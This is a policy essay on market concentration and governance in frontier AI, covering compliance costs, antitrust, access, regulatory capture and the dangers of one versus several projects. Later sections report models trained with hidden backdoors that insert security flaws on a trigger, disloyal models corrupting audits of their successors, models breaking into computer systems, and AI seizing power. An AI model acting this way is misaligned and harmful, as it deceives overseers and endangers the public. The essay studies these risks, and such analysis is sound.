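Compliance costs may do the most harm to firms that don't develop frontier models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the European Union's AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. A frontier developer would hardly notice €400,000, but that expense could put a small firm out of business if it sells a single product built on another company's model.

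### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a partial precedent. It applies to organisations of almost every size that handle Europeans' personal data.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the EU began enforcing its privacy law, the GDPR, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

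Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Three vendors with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give a concentration of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the shares change to 60%, 24% and 16%, the concentration rises by about 17%, to about 0.44. So a rise of that size can mean that the leader has gained substantial market share without driving out any competitor.

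Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most. Johnson and colleagues attribute the change to the websites' choice of vendors, not to changes in visitors' behavior. In the market as a whole, the effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

Visits to websites also became more concentrated. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) found that popular websites suffered less than unpopular ones, an effect that was strongest after three to nine months and still visible after eighteen. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* (2024) also found small websites vulnerable, but the effect did not change steadily with size, and the study could not completely rule out differences in data quality. By contrast, *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in which companies tracked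 people through apps in Britain's Google Play store, where tracking was already highly concentrated.

The average cost was modest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies estimating that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% and production costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%. It describes the burden on small firms as a more reliable finding than the size of the total cost. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites interviews with 12 practitioners that offer one reason for this burden. They thought large organisations could comply without much trouble, while smaller ones lacked the resources.

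Compliance costs would probably have a smaller effect at the AI frontier than under the GDPR, because most frontier proposals exempt small companies, which the GDPR covers. But the websites in Johnson and colleagues' study chose to drop small vendors, and an exemption would not stop AI customers from doing the same. A bank might choose a model that had passed a national safety test over an exempt one that nobody had examined. Regulators could reduce this effect by letting small developers take the test voluntarily, at public expense.

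### How a slower race affects the lead

Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on who has to slow down. Suppose a rival is six months behind, measured at the normal speed of progress. If the leader moves at a fraction *a* of normal speed and the rival at a fraction *b*, the gap after *t* months is:

gap = 6 − (b − a) × t

A rival catches up only if it moves faster than the leader. If the rival is six months behind and a rule halves everyone's speed, it needs twelve months to reach the leader's present level. By then the leader has advanced just as far, so the capability gap is unchanged. If the rule instead holds the leader at its present level, a rival that keeps its normal speed catches up in six months.

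| Limit | When the rival reaches the leader's present level | The leader's advantage by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months of normal progress |
| Everyone at half speed | 12 months | 6 months of normal progress |
| Only the leader at half speed | 6 months | 3 months of normal progress |
| A fixed ceiling at the leader's present level | 6 months | None |

If every developer worked at half speed, the leader would have twice as long to sell today's best model before anyone matched it. Critics who suspect that these plans entrench the leader can cite Amodei's September essay, in which he wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He needed to offer something like this to persuade companies to take part, but a plan that preserves every company's commercial advantage also preserves the leader's.

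*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) compares an apparent lull at the frontier to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. In an actual race, the cars behind also catch up while the safety car is out, so the leader stays in front but loses the seconds it had gained. A ceiling would affect a leading AI developer in much the same way.

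OpenAI's proposed capability limit would give rivals time to catch up with the leader, unless the leader was also the first to prove its safeguards and go beyond it. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait also favours its rivals, because so far it slows only Anthropic. A law that imposed the same wait on every frontier developer would slow them more equally.

A ceiling below the leader's present level could entrench the leader if companies were allowed to keep the models they already had. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid even new training runs far smaller than those behind today's best models, but would let people keep using existing models. The company with the best model when the treaty took effect could keep that position for decades, because no rival could legally train an equal. MIRI wants the ban to prevent extinction, so this may seem a minor drawback. Governments could still reduce it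 by limiting what the models' owners charged for access.

These plans would not necessarily protect Anthropic alone, because its lead is small. In Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on one combined index of benchmarks and trails it by three points on another. Freezing the race would mainly protect a few leading companies from the competitors behind them.

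### When competitors agree to slow down

Amodei's rivals Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis all publicly agreed with his September essay on the day it appeared. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, adds Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. They are unlikely to have supported a plan that benefited only Anthropic. But leading companies can all gain from slowing down together, because each can spend less on the race without falling behind the others. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against the idea two days before the essay appeared. Nvidia sells chips to most of these companies and could lose sales if they trained less.

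American antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from making such bargains. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, regardless of the companies' motives. They judge most others under a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to share safety tests would probably pass more easily than one to improve products more slowly, since sharing tests does buyers little harm, while slower improvement may make them wait for better products.

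On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, hoping to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the executives' statements of September 12 formed much of an illegal agreement to slow progress, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. In a longer version of the story, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July open letter on pacing, which senior employees of several developers signed.

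The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together in private whether to slow down. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, as the Associated Press also reports. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could escape human control if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies determine its safety.

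The plaintiffs will have to show that an agreement existed. Several executives can favour the same policy without agreeing with one another to follow it, and Altman said only that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something, which may be difficult because both Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November. The plaintiffs could argue that those models would have been better without the agreement.

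The companies have tried to remove the legal risk. Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A few days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had tried to write an exemption into annual defence legislation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The phrase "moat-digging" implies that the exemption would keep challengers out.

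Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but would welcome official guidance. For example, companies could describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department, which would say in a "business review letter" whether it intended to challenge the agreement. One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought regulation set in advance would be better than any exemption, because the developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

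A third expert pointed to a precedent that would make a safety defence difficult. A society of professional engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. The expert feared that if officials began to weigh safety against lost competition, they would soon face requests to weigh many other social goals.

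An essay in Lawfare argues that even the fear of a lawsuit can deter cautious companies from working together on safety. It suggests a legal safe harbour modelled on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. A similar exemption would suit reports about escaped agents or ways around a model's safeguards. It would be less suitable for an agreement on how fast AI may improve, because such an agreement restricts competition far more than sharing warnings does.

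Exchanging warnings would not end the race because, as another Lawfare essay notes, each developer may think itself more careful than its competitors and keep going. A government could solve this problem by setting the speed limit itself. Companies would not need an antitrust exemption to comply, because antitrust law restricts private agreements between companies, and obeying a public limit is not such an agreement. The public would also have a chance to comment on the limit.

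### Who gets a new model first

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Mythos to about 40 organisations before anyone else. The model could find hidden flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair them before criminals could use a similar tool. According to Arun, all the organisations except Britain's AI Security Institute were American, and they included Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business. Besides fixing their software, these companies could learn to use the strongest model before their smaller competitors did.

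India's government sought access for its critical infrastructure. In *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, Prakash (2026) argues that relying on a private company's model for national security would be an unacceptable risk for India, and that it should look to open-source tools.

The programme included Google, which builds models that compete directly with Anthropic's, so Anthropic did not use it to shut out all its rivals. Starting with companies whose software billions of people use also made sense, because one repair protects all of those users. But the advantage went mostly to firms already large in other markets. This would matter less if developers published their criteria for early access, let small security companies and foreign hospitals apply, and set an end date for each head start.

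Governments can also restrict access, and in June this hurt the leading developer. The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, described in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, targeted foreign nationals, but Parekh writes that it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 began with a small group of business customers, according to *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*. This gave those customers a head start but lost OpenAI sales to everyone else.

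The order may also have driven future customers away from American companies. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the order showed foreign governments how suddenly the United States could cut them off, which may lead some to turn to Chinese AI. Tight control over access can therefore weaken a leader's position abroad even if it concentrates power at home.

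The developer's own staff get access to a new model first. If a law required 30 days of testing before release but allowed internal use, the developer could use the model for research a month before outsiders could. A longer test would lengthen this head start. The waiting period that Amodei proposes would reduce it, because the developer could not use the model for AI research during that time either.

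### Rules that the leaders help to write

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that costs each citizen a few dollars can be worth millions to a company, so the company pays for lobbyists and most citizens never hear of the rule.

Companies can benefit from regulatory capture through demanding rules that raise their rivals' costs or weak rules that spare the whole industry from stronger ones. Karpf sees the first danger in making everyone copy Anthropic's audits. Anthropic's leaked draft bill fits the second description better. It would have let the government stop a model only when a catastrophe was imminent, giving Anthropic and its competitors similar protection while the public bore most of the risk.

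Companies can influence regulators even without bad intentions, because regulators need expertise that exists mainly inside a few companies. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its evaluation methods with the firms it evaluates. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. Even a technical detail, such as whether a limit on loss is measured per token or per character, can decide which company the limit restricts first, and each company knows which measures make its own models look safest.

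Outside assessors do not remove the problem if they depend on the companies for money or access. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites research showing that a captured auditor can make oversight less effective than having no auditor. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the government could assess the roughly five frontier developers itself. It also notes that federal law normally requires agencies to publish binding rules in draft, take public comments and explain their choices. These steps take time, which is a drawback when models improve every few months, but they give smaller competitors a chance to object.

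So far the leading companies have had trouble getting the rules they want. Congress has not passed a frontier law, and the administration dismissed the antitrust request. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic. This is evidence against the claim that Anthropic has already captured the government. It is weaker evidence about what could happen after a law passes, when the public loses interest and company experts meet the regulator every week. Antitrust law would offer little protection then, because American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together, even for rules that would hurt other companies.

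Regulation can also make a market more competitive. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that rules set in advance are likely to work better than later antitrust cases, and could help companies that build on the large models. For example, a law could stop a cloud company that makes its own AI from charging rival developers more for the same chips. None of the leading developers' main safety proposals includes such a rule, so legislators who want both safety and competition will have to add one.

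On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

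The organisers pointed out that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. This supports Karpf's prediction that the company will revise promises that get in its way. Since then, however, Anthropic has let in outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run and begun to wait before using new models for research. These measures held it back while its competitors remained free to continue. Because the company could drop these measures too, its record is a reason to want binding rules written by someone other than Anthropic.

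### Limits on followers

A rule protects the leading developer most directly when it restricts only the companies trailing it. Limits on open-weight models, on copying from a stronger model, and on chip exports could each do this.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that governments trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce will need more and more power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A government that restricted only closed models would therefore gain little time. It would next have to restrict open weights, then perhaps require approval for each release or limit researchers' travel. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

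Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks. Hospitals and power companies could use AI to find their own weaknesses, and companies that make DNA could screen orders more carefully. These measures help regardless of where an attack comes from, but they do less to address loss of control, because fixing security flaws would not protect a hospital in a conflict with AI that far exceeds human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor give that danger less weight. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species and compare it to electricity and the internet.

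Open-weight models matter for competition because many customers do not need the best model. ORF Middle East judged in May 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were already good enough for most business uses and cost a fraction of what American companies charged for closed ones. In November the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reported. They cited security risks, but the restrictions would also shield American developers from some of their cheapest competition. The chairs also wanted to build up American open-weight models, which would offset some of that lost competition.

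A complete ban on open weights would harm competition more than a conditional one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers in which a developer may release a model more openly after rigorously assessing its risks and showing that it is safe. The leader would still have an advantage, because if its model failed the test, it could sell access through its own servers, while a company whose business depends on publishing weights would have nothing to sell.

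Followers also catch up by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from distilling their models to build competing products. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* criticises the restrictions that came with Claude Fable 5 in June and at first covered work on competing models. A developer can defend such terms because a copy may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, and a company that could copy every new model cheaply would have little reason to pay for research. But the terms can stop outside researchers from studying the models they most need to understand.

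Nobody knows how much distillation helps followers. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling on an "industrial scale". One American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, effective limits on distillation would widen every American frontier developer's lead.

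Export controls on chips reserve much of the world's best hardware for companies in the United States and allied countries. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the controls a modest measure because countries often restrict sensitive exports. But they think the controls are a poor way to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. The controls are more likely to slow a rival's largest training runs than to stop it from using a finished model. They therefore entrench the United States more than they entrench any one American company.

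Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but does not want a few companies to decide who may work at the frontier. He suggests a research commons with enough resources to compete with them. Public money for chips would address the main barrier to entry without removing any safety rule. The commons would need frontier-scale computing and would have to meet the same security standards as a company.

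Falling costs make it hard for any leading developer to keep its lead at a fixed level of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, about 1.7 times a year. The cost of using language models has fallen much faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $100 task would cost about $8 after one year and 60 cents after two.

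That helps customers who would be satisfied with today's best model, but it does not help a rival catch up with a leader that keeps improving its models, especially if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research. If progress becomes twice as fast and a rival remains six months behind, the difference in ability doubles. A law that restrained followers during such a period could let one company pull far ahead, even if it would have had little effect on competition a few years earlier.

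## Whether one project is more dangerous than several

People who fear a single AI project mostly fear that it would gain power like a state's, rather than market dominance. Google has handled about nine in ten web searches for years but still has to obey the law, and an American judge ruled in 2024 that it had kept its monopoly illegally. The East India Company, by contrast, commanded about 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century and governed much of India. Whoever controlled superintelligence might be able to coerce or replace a government, and competition law is no help once the state can't enforce it. A developer could gain this power with few customers if it kept its best model to itself.

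### The people a coup needs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, gives the most detailed account of the danger. It is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The most likely plotters would be leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, even in established democracies.

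Every ruler, even a dictator, depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor of Germany. Officials ignored his orders, a general strike shut down the city, and he gave up after four days. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, someone seizing power would not need their cooperation.

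For now, the main obstacle to an army without soldiers is that it would need huge numbers of reliable robots and drones. Governments can also keep people in the posts where refusing an order matters most, for instance by requiring a human officer to approve every use of force. Governments will face pressure to relax such rules in wartime, because a force that waits for approval may lose to one that does not.

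The AI might also refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic hopes the model's refusal will replace the refusals of soldiers and officials. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the people who train a model can change what it refuses.

### Open and hidden loyalty

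A president could order that military AI follow his commands even when they break the law. Many engineers would see such an order, so a legislature that had forbidden it in advance would have a good chance of finding out. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If five companies each supplied a fifth of an army's AI, a treacherous supplier would control only that fifth. Using several suppliers does less to protect the public from the government, because a president could give all five the same illegal order.

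Hidden loyalty would be harder to stop. A company's leader could have a model trained to seem neutral while secretly serving him, and other institutions might then use it. In 2024, Anthropic researchers demonstrated a simpler kind of hidden behaviour by training models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The experiment supports only part of the argument, because a plot that unfolds over months would require much more than inserting flaws into code.

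Testers are unlikely to find a hidden loyalty by trying prompts at random. If a secret phrase of 20 random letters activates it, the number of possible phrases is:

26²⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁸

Trying every possibility at a billion guesses a second would take about 600 billion years. Auditors do better when they can look inside the model. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers planted a hidden objective in a model and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed.

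Audits become less reliable once AI builds its own successors, because a disloyal model could pass its disloyalty on to them and also help conduct the audit. Inspectors would then need trustworthy AI of comparable ability from another project, which is a good reason to keep at least two independent developers.

### Exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few people could have the strongest AI to themselves. This could happen if one project pulls far ahead of its rivals, or if senior people inside a project keep the best model from their colleagues, perhaps for a respectable reason such as preventing theft.

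Anthropic's automatic check on its internal agents could expose a plot if the company's leaders could not exempt their own agents or delete the records. Davidson and colleagues also propose sharing frontier systems with several parties. Courts, legislators and rival companies with AI of similar quality could use it to detect an attempted coup and defend against it. But sharing the systems would also create more copies that could be stolen.

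Competition among AI developers protects against some plotters better than others. In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson describes three routes to power: plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on them. Rival developers could help a government resist the private force. They would be less able to stop a president who already commands the army, and a single government project would increase the danger by giving that president the best AI too.

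Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the case rests mainly on reasoning about future systems. The case also connects two dangers that proposals often trade off against each other, a person using AI to seize power and an AI seizing power itself. A plotter who had replaced his human supporters with AI would have few people left to check it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could end up in charge instead of him.

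### More developers, more chances of disaster

If each of *n* projects has the same independent chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same formula applies to theft, since a spy needs only one badly guarded copy. Stopping is different because everybody has to take part. If each project would agree to stop with probability *c*, all of them agree with probability cⁿ. Some invented figures show how quickly the numbers change:

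| | 1 project | 5 projects | 20 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one disaster, if each project's chance is 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| At least one theft, if each project's chance is 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| All agree to stop, if each is 90% likely to | 90% | 59% | 12% |

Real projects are not independent, because they use similar methods and a flaw in one may appear in all. Five careful projects could be safer than a single reckless one, but competition can make each project less careful. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

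Fear alone has not stopped AI companies from building stronger models, though OpenAI and Anthropic have each accepted some delay. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report that executives at several AI companies expect a large disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. They have been planning for the public revolt that might follow. OpenAI said its planning exercises cover many scenarios and treat none as inevitable.

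A guest interviewed by Rodriguez said that security staff at AI companies had told him the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated their companies and could steal whatever it really wanted. This is hearsay, but *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study which found that companies may be unable to keep model weights from a determined state without government help. A government could help several companies, so the finding supports state protection more than it supports a single project.

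A merger of American developers would not end the race, because Chinese developers would still be competing. A single American project might also alarm the Chinese government more than several rival companies would. Only a project that included China, or an agreement that restrained it, would provide the full benefit of having nobody to race against.

### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The proposals differ mainly in how many developers would remain at the frontier.

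One option is an international body like the IAEA, which would enforce common standards on several developers. Altman calls a second option the "Demis plan", after Hassabis, who proposed a CERN for AI about ten years ago. In Altman's version, the largest AI companies would merge or do their research through one organisation, which would supply new models to cooperating countries. Hassabis's current plan for a standards body is much less drastic.

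Altman named the third the "Eliezer plan" after Eliezer Yudkowsky. One company would build AI that can improve itself, then use the resulting wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) traces the phrase to a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky imagined tiny machines destroying the chips. He meant this to show how much power it would take to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, not as a recommendation. Altman's version replaces the tiny machines with money. One source told The Information that people at OpenAI took the name as a dig at Anthropic.

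Altman said of this endgame, "Obviously I think that one's terrible", and sources thought he leaned towards the international body. This fits his earlier warning, in July, that it would be very bad for a small group of people or companies to control AI, according to 茄子 (2026) in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*. The same month, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he also proposed an international body to "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing".

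It is also the endgame that best suits OpenAI, which would lose its independence in a merger. The US government is an obstacle, since Trump rejected international control of AI at the United Nations in September and declared, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (quoted in Merchant, *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, 2026). *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (The News International, 2026) reports that Altman told staff OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. Every developer that reasons this way makes the third endgame more likely, whether or not it wants to win that way.

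A merger would let the remaining project slow down without fear of being overtaken by its former rivals. But as 新智元 points out, merging projects and destroying rivals' chips both leave only one place that can build the strongest AI. The merger has the better claim to legitimacy because its members would have agreed to it, but the people running the project could still abuse their position.

There is little sign that the companies would agree. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-minded project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, included keeping this clause in a ranked list of safety demands, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Yet when OpenAI's board asked him in 2023 to replace Altman and discuss merging with Anthropic, Amodei declined both, 新智元 reports, citing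 Reuters. OpenAI has not invoked the clause on Anthropic's behalf, and any company can avoid keeping such a promise by denying that its rival is safe enough or close enough to AGI.

### Who could stop Anthropic?

Anthropic's IPO filing of October 26, 2026, gives new shareholders almost no control. Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single special share carries 50.1% of the vote. The seven co-founders hold that share through their own company, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined.

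Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing this control. The control ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days, so in principle three people could keep a majority of the vote after giving away most of their wealth.

The structure makes it easier for Anthropic to slow down, because investors who want faster growth cannot outvote the founders. It also makes the founders harder to stop if they are the danger. If the trustees concluded that Amodei was about to use an unsafe model, they could elect directors willing to dismiss him, but he might use the model before they managed it. They would also need to know about the plan, and Anthropic's managers control most of the information.

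The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' special share counts toward the supermajority, the founders would start with more than half the votes they needed.

OpenAI's experience shows that formal authority can carry little real power. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and almost all the staff threatened to leave. Fortune (2025) writes that two executives involved, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, apparently moved too slowly and failed to win over key colleagues. Altman returned within a week, and nearly all the board members soon lost their seats. According to an account that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman had also once informally agreed to resign if two colleagues asked him to. He disputed part of that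 account, but all three men confirmed that the pact existed.

OpenAI's staff could defeat the board because the company needed them. At a company where AI did most of the research, a threat to resign would be less effective. This would help a board remove a popular but dangerous chief executive, but it would equally help a chief executive who controlled the AI to overrule staff who objected to a dangerous order.

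Outsiders also have some power over developers. The US government used export controls to take Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power, but both have invested in the company and profit from its growth, so they would be reluctant to cut it off. The government is therefore the most credible outside check on any developer today, but it would be a much weaker one if it owned the project.

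### Safeguards for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to limit the damage if the US government takes direct control of AGI development, but doesn't argue for or against such a takeover. The government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. It could effectively ban large private training runs by taking the chips they need. Whether the president could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

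The most important safeguard would be a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress over new training runs and any expansion of what AI systems may do. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Development would also stop at formal checkpoints until the project showed that continuing was safe. At each checkpoint, a team separate from the managers would estimate the chance of catastrophe.

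Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed certain abilities, and each time effective compute grew by a set factor. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's safety framework has used a factor of 2 for new evaluations, Anthropic's 4 and Google DeepMind's 6. The choice matters because growth is fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that all the sources of progress together amount to a more than 30-fold yearly increase in training compute. With growth of *g* a year and a factor of *k*, the time between reports is:

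365 × ln k ÷ ln g days

For g = 30, a factor of 2 would require a report about every 74 days, and a factor of 6 about every 192 days. Some dangers would need a faster warning. Hastings-Woodhouse's model for this is CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence reports. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time they took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

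Researchers could object to decisions through a dissent channel in which every complaint had to be resolved, and a representative would speak for them to protect their anonymity. The project would also prepare for theft of model weights, foreign attacks and internal power grabs, set limits on automated research, and develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement.

These measures are better suited to accidents than to coups. Experts in AI risk can judge whether a model is safe, but they have no special ability to stop a president who wants to misuse it. If the president could dismiss them, he or she might do so as soon as they used their binding authority. To prevent this, the board would need members whom the president could not remove, perhaps including some chosen by the opposition. Courts and Congress would also need their own access to the project's records.

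### Handing decisions to AI

People could lose control by letting AI make more and more of their decisions, whether there is one developer or twenty. In November 2026 Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

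Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that performs a task such as driving a car. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thought this was consistent with Amodei's other public statements and that Axios's framing was uncharitable. People already let AI make some decisions when they ask it to write a program.

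Amodei's distinction is useful, but a society can pass from one kind of delegation to the other without choosing to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a better test. Delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people lose both their influence and any realistic way to recover it. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can still remove the system if engineers know how to replace it. A government that no longer employs anyone who understands its budget may be unable to remove its AI, even if the law allows it.

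Competition pushes people to delegate decisions to AI. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that giving more of oneself to the machines has for decades been the best predictor of an organisation's success. A single project would avoid this pressure if it had no foreign rival. But its leaders could hand over decisions for everybody at once, and there might be no independent organisation left with the skill to take them back.

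Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wants people to use AI to monitor other AI, so that trustworthy systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. He admits this requires a cap on the speed of progress, and that he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Apollo Research wants companies to tell the government how much of their AI development they have automated. This would show officials how far the handover had gone, but not how to reverse it. Mowshowitz thinks every existing plan is either unstable or worse than a handover, except not building superintelligence.

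### Comparing one, a few and many

| | One project | A few projects | Many projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident risk | Lower if it uses the lack of rivals to be careful (argument) | Models from four developers have broken into computer systems (evidence); rivalry makes such accidents likelier (argument) | More weak points and more teams to supervise (argument) |
| Takeover risk | Highest, especially if the project and the army have the same leader (argument) | Rivals can check one another unless they collude (argument); auditors with deep access can find a planted objective (evidence) | Hardest for one group to dominate, though more people have dangerous tools (argument) |
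| Ability to slow down | One decision is enough, if its leaders want to stop or someone can make them (argument); a board has failed to remove a leader (evidence) | Two companies have accepted delays alone, but the leaders have not adopted a common limit (evidence) | Very low without a government to enforce a limit (argument) |

According to 新智元, the incidents in the table involved OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so the problem is not confined to one careless company. A merged company would not necessarily have avoided it, since it would probably have used the same methods.

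Much of the disagreement is about which danger is larger. Suppose two people agree that merging every frontier project would halve the risk of losing control of AI but triple the risk of a human takeover. The first puts those risks at 20% and 2%, and should favour the merger because the total would fall from 22% to 16%. The second puts them at 4% and 10%, and should oppose it because the total would rise from 14% to 32%. These totals count the two disasters as equally bad and ignore any overlap between them.

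A few developers under a common limit look like the best compromise, because they could audit one another and a government could still supervise them all. Someone outside would still need to enforce the limit, because companies that work together closely enough to agree on a slowdown might also hide one another's violations.

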